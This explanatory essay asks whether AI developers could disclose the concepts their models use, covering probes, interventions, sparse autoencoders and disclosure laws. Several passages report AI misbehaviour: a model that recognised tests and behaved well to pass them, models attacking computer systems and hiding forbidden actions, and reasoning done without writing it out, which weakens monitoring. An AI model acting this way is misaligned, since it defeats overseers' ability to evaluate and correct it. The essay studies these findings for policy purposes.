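# Could an AI developer meaningfully disclose the concepts its model uses?

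## What would a disclosure of a model's concepts contain?

A concept inventory is a hypothetical disclosure in which an AI developer lists the concepts its model uses and gives the evidence for each. A concept here is a property that a person can describe, such as "this is legal text", "the user is a child" or "this is a test". Developers can already report how their models answer test questions. An inventory would also cover what happens between the question and the answer, so it would depend on interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks.

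Job screening shows why someone might want such a list. Suppose an employer removes names and pronouns from job applications and has a language model mark each one "interview" or "reject". One applicant mentions that she belongs to a netball club. Most netball players are women, so the model may infer her sex from the club, and this may raise or lower her chances. Neither she nor the employer can tell from the mark alone whether this happened.

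Meyer (2018), in *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, relayed a Reuters report that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool which had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women-only colleges. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Language models can infer gender from subtler cues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,000 variants of 100 résumés without personal identifiers by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, then asked models to guess each candidate's gender. Given only the languages, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.474 on a scale where 1 is perfect and coin-flipping gives about 0.5. Activities such as a robotics club raised the score to 0.774, and all four kinds of detail together raised it to 0.980. The researchers deliberately chose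 stereotyped details, so gender is probably harder to guess from real résumés. They also asked the models to guess gender, which the models might not do while screening candidates.

### How a model turns text into activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of attention and a feed-forward (or MLP) block. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and copies in a weighted mix of information from those tokens. This is how information about "netball" can reach the point in the text where the model gives its verdict. The feed-forward block processes each token separately.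 It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the result. Each number in the longer list is the output of one neuron.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what was there before:

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier parts have added, and every later part takes it as input. A model's activations at a layer are the numbers it computes there while processing a piece of text. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token, here "interview" or "reject".

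Nothing in this arithmetic is labelled as sex or sport. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The developer therefore has no list of the model's concepts and must go and find them.

Concepts would be easiest to read if each had its own neuron, but often a single neuron may respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. In the residual stream, the individual numbers have no special status, because the parts of the model that read the stream can pick out any combination of them. A concept may then correspond to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across the whole vector. The strength of the concept in a given text is how far the vector extends along that direction. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds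 for some concepts and fails for others.

A vector of 1,000 numbers has only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a model might need more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store the extra concepts by letting directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. For example, two numbers can store three concepts if the concepts' directions point 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A network that treats negative readings as zero recovers the right values exactly. When two concepts are present at once, each reads 0.5, half its true strength, so the scheme suits concepts that seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general tradeoff,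 in which a nonlinear readout suppresses the interference between rare concepts but also shrinks the true values.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. It predicts neurons with several unrelated meanings, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can also arise when a model has spare capacity, and researchers still dispute how poor a guide neurons are to a model's concepts. A developer therefore cannot find the number of entries in an inventory of concepts by counting neurons or dimensions. The developer has to search for the directions that represent concepts, most commonly with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a set of directions from the model's activations.

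Some of what the search finds may have no name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. A disclosure rule could not use so broad a definition, because a written inventory can cover only the concepts that people can put into words.

### Decodable, represented, used

The statement "this model uses the concept 'the applicant is a woman'" could mean any of three claims, and a developer could publish the weakest while readers took it for the strongest.

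The weakest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, called a probe, can separate women's applications from men's. This test is easy to pass because the activations certainly carry information about netball, and the probe can learn that netball goes with women even if the model never links the two.

A stronger claim is that the model represents the concept as a unit, meaning that a single thing inside it, typically a direction, tracks whether the applicant is a woman, regardless of whether the cue is a name, a club or a college. According to Meyer, Amazon's tool penalised a word and two colleges. It may have had no unit for "woman", in which case a truthful inventory could list the word and the colleges without mentioning sex. Some philosophers set further requirements for representation. *Representation in large language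 models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, under which the system must use the information for its task and must be capable, in principle, of getting it wrong, though the paper rejects the second requirement. An inventory does better to report representation and use separately, since a developer has to test them in different ways.

The strongest claim is that the model acts on the concept, so that changing the representation changes the model's decisions. Only this claim justifies the word "uses", and only an intervention can support it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung holds correlations, the middle rung the effects of deliberate changes, and the top rung what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence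 from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. For example, activations at some layer may predict an outcome without causing it, because a different concept in an earlier layer drives both.

Features that match a probe for a concept can have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They took an existing probe for truth, split one layer's activations into 16,384 candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, and ranked the features twice, by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed.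 Removing features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. On statements not used in the ranking, removing features high on both lists flipped about 12 percent of answers, against 8.5 percent for the probe-only features, so the difference is one of degree. Even so, a developer who filled an inventory from the probe's weights would have listed many features with little effect on the answer.

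Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. Replacing the middle-layer activations at the objects' positions changed the model's count, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but the replacements had no effect.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models use concepts of race and gender when screening résumés. They averaged a model's activations over texts about men and over texts about women, took the difference as the direction for gender, and did the same for race. Then, while the model screened résumés, they moved every activation to the midpoint along both directions. Before the edit, realistic prompts produced gaps of up to 12 percent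 in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Afterwards, the gaps were typically under 1 percent and always below 2.5 percent. The directions for race came from texts that signalled race through names, yet the edit also reduced the bias that appeared when college affiliation was the only cue. This is fairly good evidence, at least for race, of a single unit that responds to many cues. The models' written explanations would not have revealed the bias, since the researchers searched them for any mention of race or gender and found none.

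Interventions can also mislead. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which an edit changed the answer by activating a route the model had not been using. They also note that if a model has a second route to the same decision, removing a concept it does use may change nothing. A "no effect" entry in an inventory therefore doesn't establish that the model doesn't use the concept.

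### One honest entry

For the screening model, an entry worth reading would need about this much:

| Field | Content for "the applicant is a woman" |
| --- | --- |
| Name | The label, and the neighbouring concepts that the developer ruled out, such as "the text mentions women" |
| Location | The layer or layers, and the direction itself as a list of numbers |
| Triggers | Passages that activate it strongly, a random sample of weaker ones, and near misses that leave it inactive |
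| Effect on outputs | The change in interview rates when the developer neutralises the direction, beside the change from a random direction |
| Error rate | How often it activates for men's applications and stays inactive for women's |
| Method | The tool that found it, the data and settings, and the searches that failed |

Near misses matter because they distinguish similar concepts. For example, an application from a man who volunteered at a women's shelter can test whether a concept is "the applicant is a woman" or "the text mentions women", but a page of hand-picked successes would not include it. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade a label that rests only on selected examples as weak evidence, and Barez and colleagues complain that published work often leaves out failures and coverage statistics. A disclosure of a concept's location should also state that finding one direction that shifts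 a behaviour does not rule out other representations of the same concept in the model.

For each concept, a disclosure should give the direction and size of its effect and the task in which it was measured. Stating only that a model uses a job applicant's sex would not show which sex it favours, by how much or in which tasks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared thirteen models and found one that favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points, and two with no gap between the sexes. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, favoured women by 5.8 points. The direction can also depend on the task. When Tan and colleagues had models score résumés one at a time, men's ranked above women's in all four ethnic groups they studied. When the models instead compared each résumé with a neutral one, women's ranked higher among Indian and Malay candidates.

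### Four tests and three readers

Four tests can show how a list of such entries fails as a disclosure. The list is complete to the extent that it includes the concepts the model uses. It is faithful if each entry accurately describes what the model represents and whether the model acts on it. It resists gaming if a developer cannot satisfy the rule while withholding what matters. It is verifiable if an outsider can check it without taking the developer's word.

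Researchers already have measures for the first two, though usually for one behaviour at a time. Barez and colleagues, for example, measure the share of inputs on which the components a researcher has identified make a real difference to the behaviour under study. An inventory would need such measures for everything the model does. The other two tests arise because disclosure would be a legal duty, and whoever writes the list may have something to hide. A list with ten thousand true entries about grammar and none about sex would pass the test of faithfulness but give the applicant no useful information.

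In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) group policymakers with auditors as readers who need system-level summaries, and say that end users need a high-level rationale in human terms. But policymakers and auditors would need different things from an inventory of concepts. A regulator would want a short statement, comparable between developers, of whether the model acts on sex or any other protected characteristic, how strongly and in which tasks. The most valuable finding for a regulator would be that the model does not act on any of them, but Orgad and colleagues regard the problem of making credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

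An auditor has to repeat the work, so a summary is of little use to them. They need the direction, the test résumés, the code and a record of the failed searches. They also need white-box access, which is permission to examine the model's weights and activations as well as its answers.

The applicant wants to know whether she would have got the interview if the model had represented her as a man. Her question belongs on the top rung of the ladder that Joshi and colleagues describe, and they consider claims on that rung largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The developer could rerun her application with the direction for sex neutralised and report whether the mark changed, but this would support a claim only about that edit to that application. A general list of concepts would not answer her question, because an average effect of two percentage points is compatible with her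 sex having decided her case or having made no difference.

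## What do laws require and developers publish today?

The AI laws that the European Union, California and New York have passed require developers to provide information about design, testing, training data and risk, but none requires a developer to list the concepts its model uses. A much older American lending rule comes closer, because it requires a lender to name the factors behind a refusal.

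| Provision | What it requires | Who receives it | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(e) | The logic and main design choices of a high-risk system, and an assessment of measures that help people interpret its outputs | Authorities and certifying bodies | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions that let the organisation using the system interpret its outputs | That organisation | The same dates |
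| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The person affected, on request | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Architecture, size, training methods, data and energy use of a general-purpose model | Authorities, on request | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access to a general-purpose model for official evaluation | The European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
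| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework, and prompt reports of safety incidents | The public and the state | 1 January 2027 |
| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | The refused applicant | Long in force |

### The European Union

The AI Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, so the software's maker will have to write the technical documentation set out in Annex IV. Point 2(b) covers the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". That phrase is the closest the Act comes to covering a model's internals. The maker of a scoring formula with twenty inputs could comply by listing their weights. A language model has billions of parameters, and none of them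 means anything alone, so its maker could only answer in generalities. The wording doesn't require the maker to search for a direction that represents the applicant's sex.

Point 2(e) and Article 13 concern how to interpret outputs. An employer must receive enough information to understand what a mark of "reject" means and how far to rely on it. Accuracy figures, known weaknesses and advice on use could satisfy this requirement, and a developer could write them without examining the model's activations.

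The EU also delayed these duties when it amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex moves the start of the high-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027. These uses include employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI in regulated products now start in August 2028. A screening tool put on the market before the rules take effect is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Smaller firms may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission has not yet written.

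The right in Article 86 comes closest to what the rejected netball player wants. A person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output may ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended timetable, shows no exception for this article, so it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so an applicant rejected today would probably struggle to rely on it. Even after that, the employer could answer that the tool compared her experience with the job description and that a recruiter confirmed the result. Even if that were true, she would not know whether the model had inferred her sex or acted on it.

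Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models that many of these tools run on, have had their own duties since August 2025. Annex XI repeats the phrase about the relevance of parameters and also requires a description of testing for the models that pose the greatest risk. Developers must show this documentation to authorities on request but need not publish it.

Authorities have more power to inspect models than the documentation rules suggest. Under Article 92, the Commission can request access to a general-purpose model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording does not mention activations, but the Commission could argue that it covers them. The 2026 amendments add powers over AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can order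 the maker to give access to such a system and explain it, can appoint outside experts, and can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses. An official who suspected sex discrimination could therefore ask about that one concept, but the maker would not be required to have studied it beforehand.

Many screening tools come from vendors that rent another company's model, and a vendor that can reach the model only through an interface cannot search its activations. The amended Article 25 helps a little. When someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known failure modes and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate paragraph requires the vendor and its model supplier to agree in writing on the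 information and access the vendor needs, but lets them decide how much that is.

Another amendment, the new Article 4a, affects the evidence behind an inventory entry. To measure whether a model acts on ethnicity, a developer needs test applications from people whose ethnicity it knows, and EU law restricts the use of such data. Article 4a allows their use for detecting and correcting bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice. The developer may not share the data and must delete them once it has corrected the bias, so an auditor who wanted to repeat the measurement could find that the test set no longer existed. Invented résumés avoid this problem but are less realistic.

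Technical standards might have turned the Act's general phrases into specific tests, but few exist. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and refers developers to a code of practice.

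In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues argue that interpretability research has no standardised way to audit its findings. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind one behaviour in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues list checks that an auditor could already apply, such as running an interpretability method on a random model to see whether it "finds" concepts there too. They want the research community to refine these checks before anyone relies on them.

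### American laws on frontier models

SB 53 and the RAISE Act address catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce these risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising the assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The statute does not require them to report on interpretability. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it lets developers redact trade secrets if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. A rule on concept inventories would need versions of both provisions. The trade secret exception would be harder to draft, because a developer could plausibly call the whole inventory a secret.

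New York's legislature reworked the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. Neither law addresses employers or lenders, so a model could treat every woman who applies for a job or loan unfairly without either law requiring a disclosure.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) is still a bill in Congress. Its 2023 predecessor would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure standards for a model's training data, limitations and test performance, but not for its internal concepts.

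### The reasons a lender must give

When an American lender refuses credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and an answer such as "you did not reach the qualifying score" is insufficient. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, according to the commentary.

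The commentary also offers lenders a way to find the principal reasons. On a traditional scorecard every factor earns points and the points add up to a score. For each factor, the lender can calculate:

shortfall = average points of applicants who only just passed − this applicant's points

The lender's reasons for refusing an applicant are the factors on which she scored furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed. Suppose those applicants averaged 65 points for payment history and 22 for time in their current job, and a refused applicant scored 40 and 20. She fell short by 25 points on payment history and 2 on job time, so the lender gives her payment history as the reason.

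This works because somebody chose the factors, named them and assigned points to each. A language model that reads a loan application has no such list. The lender could delete parts of the application and see how the decision changes, which would identify the influential passages but not the concepts the model formed from them. Suppose a model refused an applicant because it inferred from her netball club that she was a woman. Giving "membership of a sports club" as the reason would accurately describe the input but hide the discrimination.

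The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for the rule, addressed complex models in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it did not exempt lenders from giving specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex to explain. In the second, from 2023, it told them not to simply choose the closest-sounding reason on a sample form. In one example, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession. The bureau considered "insufficient projected income" an inadequate reason, even if the lender believed her profession mattered because of what it implied about her income. The same standard would suit an inventory of a model's concepts, because a developer may be tempted to replace an awkward label with a similar but more respectable one. A later CFPB leadership can withdraw the circulars, which are only guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons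 would remain because it is in the statute and the regulation.

The credit rule shows that a legislature can require companies to name factors, and that a short, specific answer to one person can work. It offers less help with how to find the factors. In practice, it can also limit which models a lender uses. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, gives mortgage assessment as a case where the inability to see inside a model is "literally a legal blocker" to using it. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells such models and hopes to profit from explaining them, but the point holds regardless, because a lender that cannot give reasons for a model's decisions cannot lawfully let the model make them.

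### What developers publish without being told to

The largest voluntary releases are dictionaries, the sets of directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Each direction, called a feature, may represent one concept. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, with dictionaries for every size of its open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Dictionaries for Qwen, the open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, followed in 2026.

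A release of this kind is strong on two fields of an honest entry, location and method. Anyone can download the directions, run the model and see which texts activate a feature. Names are weaker, since another language model usually writes them after reading examples. Error rates and measured effects on decisions, the fields that would matter most to a job applicant, are largely missing. Researchers can fill in some of them because the models are open too. But Gemma Scope 2, the most thorough public disclosure of a Google model's concepts, covers models that most of Google's users never use. Google's commercial products run on Gemini, for which Gemma Scope 2 contains no dictionary.

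Anthropic's recent tools follow a similar pattern. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve a "lens", a mathematical map that turns the activations at a middle layer into a readout of words. The original lens measured how small changes at that layer affect what comes later and averaged the result over many positions in text, but some noisy positions spoiled the average. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate map to each group and largely discards the groups that read out badly. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They released the code, the lenses and a public demonstration that runs on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Outsiders can use this tool from Anthropic's research programme to inspect Qwen but not Claude, whose weights are closed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also ask readers to treat the result as preliminary,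 like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

For closed models, the public learns about internal concepts mainly from system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models. One finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks much like an inventory entry for the concept "this is a test". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model had an unexpected 0 percent rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

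Because this result comes from an intervention, it is evidence that the model uses the concept, and it measures the size of the effect in a stated setting. It does not show that 8 percent is the model's true rate, since Nanda and colleagues describe the correction as partial. The researchers looked for this concept because the test results had made them suspicious. A reader of the system card cannot tell which other concepts they searched for, how many they never considered, or whether a different direction would have given 3 percent or 20 percent.

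System cards also report on what models write while reasoning, which an outsider can read without special tools, but this evidence is becoming less useful. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider would gain more from a disclosure of a model's internal concepts when the model writes down less of its reasoning.

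### How mature the developers think the tools are

In his essay, Amodei is optimistic about interpretability but opposes mandating it. He describes the goal as an "MRI for AI" that would reliably diagnose a model's problems, and predicts one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Its researchers had already found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the features would have covered at most 3 percent of the model's concepts, even if each feature were a separate concept.

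Amodei argued that a mandatory scan would be premature because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He proposed that companies instead disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. SB 53 later adopted the disclosure of practices but left out interpretability. Amodei's company would be subject to any mandate, so his advice warrants some caution. His objection has force against requiring a complete inventory, but less against a narrow duty. For hiring, a law could clearly require a developer to find the model's direction for sex, neutralise it and report how interview rates change.

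In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the team had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring success on concrete tasks. They still considered near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach", though they did not rule it out.

Part of their reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of the team's 2024. The team had hoped for an interpretable account of any activation. It judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed the activations and how few features it needed to do so, and improved on both measures without learning what the remaining error meant. The team learned more from tests on practical tasks, though many of the results were disappointing. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable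 features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. A regulator who accepted reconstruction accuracy as proof of a good inventory would repeat the team's mistake.

Anthropic announced its own change of direction on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that for years the team mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned thoughts that a model does not write down and finding the causes of specific incidents. Lindsey says the shift is urgent because models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is weaker evidence against a full inventory than the DeepMind team's account, since a team can postpone a goal without finding it impossible. But both companies now focus on specific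 questions about particular behaviours, so a law that demanded a complete list would require something neither team is prioritising.

### How a disclosure can miss its purpose

Even if the tools improve and a developer publishes an accurate list of its model's concepts, the list could still achieve very little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies behind laws that require developers to describe their training data. Each fallacy has a counterpart in concept disclosure.

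They call the mismatch between a law's goal and the information it demands a specification gap. For example, California's AB 2013 makes developers say whether their training data include personal information, but a person still can't check whether the developer used hers. Similarly, disclosing that "the model represents gender" wouldn't tell a job applicant whether gender affected the decision about her. A rule meant to prevent discrimination in hiring has to require developers to disclose how a concept affects hiring decisions. A rule meant to expose models that behave well only when tested has to require different information, so one all-purpose list of concepts would probably serve neither goal.

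An impact gap opens when nobody acts on what a company discloses. Shen and colleagues cite research which found that most people neither understand nor use the large amounts of information they get from mandatory disclosures, and warnings that disclosure can let companies appear to reform without changing much. A list of thirty million features would be an extreme case of too much information. The credit rule avoids the problem by giving a few reasons to the applicant, who has a motive to read them and can then correct an error or pay off a debt. The equivalent for an inventory might be a threshold. If the model's interview rate changed by more than a set amount when the developer neutralised sex, the employer would not be allowed to use the model until the developer had fixed it.

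A legal duty to disclose also doesn't ensure compliance, and the problems of enforcing it are very similar for data and concepts. Shen and colleagues separate two checks on a data disclosure, whether the developer used the data it listed and whether it listed all the data it used. They consider the second check very difficult unless the inspector already knows what to look for. An inspector with access to the model could likewise test any listed concept, but would have no obvious place to start looking for one the developer had left out. Shen and colleagues also describe a form of access to training data in which an outsider names a document and is told whether the dataset contains it. A regulator could similarly name a concept, such as "the applicant is a woman", and require the developer to test for it. The developer would then have no say in which concepts were tested, but the regulator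 would learn nothing about concepts it had not thought to name.

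## How does dictionary learning produce a list of concepts?

Dictionary learning finds directions in a model's activations before they are labeled, so it can find concepts that no regulator thought to name. A developer would collect activations at one layer, train a sparse autoencoder on them, gather the texts that most activate each direction, or feature, and have a language model label the feature based on those texts.

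### Learning the directions

To collect activations, the developer runs a large body of text through the model and records the residual stream at the chosen layer, which gives one vector per token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used activations from 40 billion tokens to train a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4.

The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns each activation into a strength for every feature, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this form for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet:

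strength of feature i = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

reconstruction = b + strength₁ × d₁ + strength₂ × d₂ + …

Here x is the activation, dᵢ is the direction of feature i in the dictionary, and b is a vector that is the same for every text. To detect feature i, the encoder multiplies x by a separate vector, eᵢ, number by number, then adds up the products and adds a constant, cᵢ. ReLU turns a negative result into zero.

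Training adjusts all of these numbers except x, a little at a time, to lower a loss:

loss = squared length of (x − reconstruction) + λ × sum of the strengths

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, whose weight, λ, the developer sets. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild each activation from thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to match anything a person could name. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which were trained with the penalty, had fewer than 300 features active on an average token, out of a million or more. The formula assumes that every direction has length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving a feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction.

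Neither term measures whether a feature makes sense to a person. Researchers hope that if a few directions are enough to rebuild each activation, people will be able to name those directions, but they have to check this afterwards.

### A worked example

Take an activation of only two numbers, x = (2.0, 0.3), and a dictionary of three directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

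Multiplying x by each direction, number by number, and adding the products gives readings of 2.0, −0.74 and −1.26. If only one feature may be active, the code is 2.0 on d₁, which has the largest reading, and zero on the others. The reconstruction is (2.0, 0) and the leftover is (0, 0.3). The squared length of the leftover is 0.09 and that of the activation is 4.09, so 2.2 percent of the squared length is unexplained. For real dictionaries, researchers average the error over many activations and divide it by the error from always guessing the average activation, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained.

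If d₁ stood for "sport", the dictionary would describe this activation as "sport, strength 2.0". The leftover 0.3 could be noise or a trace of another concept, and the calculation does not show which. Using d₁ and d₂ together would remove the leftover, since 2.17 × d₁ + 0.35 × d₂ is approximately (2.0, 0.3). But an encoder that simply takes readings would never find that code, because the activation's reading along d₂ is negative. Finding the best code for every activation is generally intractable, so sparse autoencoders use a quick one-step estimate. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest that such a simple encoder may not be able to learn the best codes.

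Training also adjusts the directions. If most of the activations that used d₁ were close to (2.0, 0.3), training would tilt d₁ about 9 degrees towards them and the leftover would disappear. A feature's direction is therefore a compromise between the activations that use it, which depend on the texts in the training set.

### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

The rule that only one feature may be active is an example of TopK, the method that Gao and colleagues used. The encoder computes every feature's strength, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs no sparsity penalty, and the developer can choose the number of active features directly.

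Under the older ReLU rule, every positive strength is kept, and only the penalty limits how many there are. The penalty also shrinks the strengths that remain. In the example, with λ = 0.4, a strength of 2.0 gives an error of 0.09 and a penalty of 0.80, for a total of 0.89. A strength of 1.8 gives an error of 0.13 and a penalty of 0.72, for a total of 0.85. Training therefore settles on 1.8, and the dictionary understates how strongly the concept is present.

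JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, which training also adjusts. A strength above the threshold passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. The penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths, so it doesn't shrink those strengths. Suppose the activation were (0.4, 0.1) and the threshold for d₁ were 0.5. JumpReLU would leave no feature active, whereas TopK with k = 1 would keep d₁ at 0.4. The number of active features can therefore vary with JumpReLU, while TopK gives a comma as many as the word "netball". In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) chose JumpReLU for Google's dictionaries, partly because it let them penalise features that are active too often. They eliminated every feature that was active more than 10 percent of the time.

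These rules normally allow only positive strengths, so a dictionary needs separate entries for opposite concepts. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained dictionaries often contain both a direction and its near opposite. If "formal" and "informal" were opposite directions in a model, an inventory would list them as two concepts.

### From directions to labels

After training, a feature is only an index number and a direction. To find out what it might represent, the developer runs more text through the model and the autoencoder and sorts the passages by how strongly they activate the feature. For feature 31164353 in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that almost all the passages with the strongest activations mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Passages with weaker activations mention similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The feature also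 activates on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Weak activations can be stranger, as when a feature for transit infrastructure, such as tunnels and ferries, responds to mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use.

Labelling a dictionary of 12 million features by hand, at five minutes each, would take one person about 500 working years, so developers give the job to a language model. McDougall and colleagues describe a procedure in which a labelling model receives passages that activate a feature and passages that do not, and writes an explanation of the feature. A model then receives the explanation with a shuffled set of passages and tries to pick out those that activate the feature. Its success rate becomes the explanation's score, though an explanation can score well and still be inaccurate. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of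 Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source version that also scores how well an explanation predicts the effects of changing the feature. This score helps with features that the other methods fail to explain.

Labels can arrive well after the directions. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse features, was still finishing the labels for some of the Gemma 3 models in January 2026, the month after Google released the dictionaries. Its page for one feature of the 27-billion-parameter model draws on 238,145 prompts but has no label, only a button to generate one with Claude Haiku 4.5. Neuronpedia has also tried labeling features without example texts, by feeding a feature's direction to a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in free text. This sometimes gives a reasonable label.

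### What the developer has to choose

Two developers could follow this procedure on the same model and publish quite different lists, because the procedure leaves at least five large choices open.

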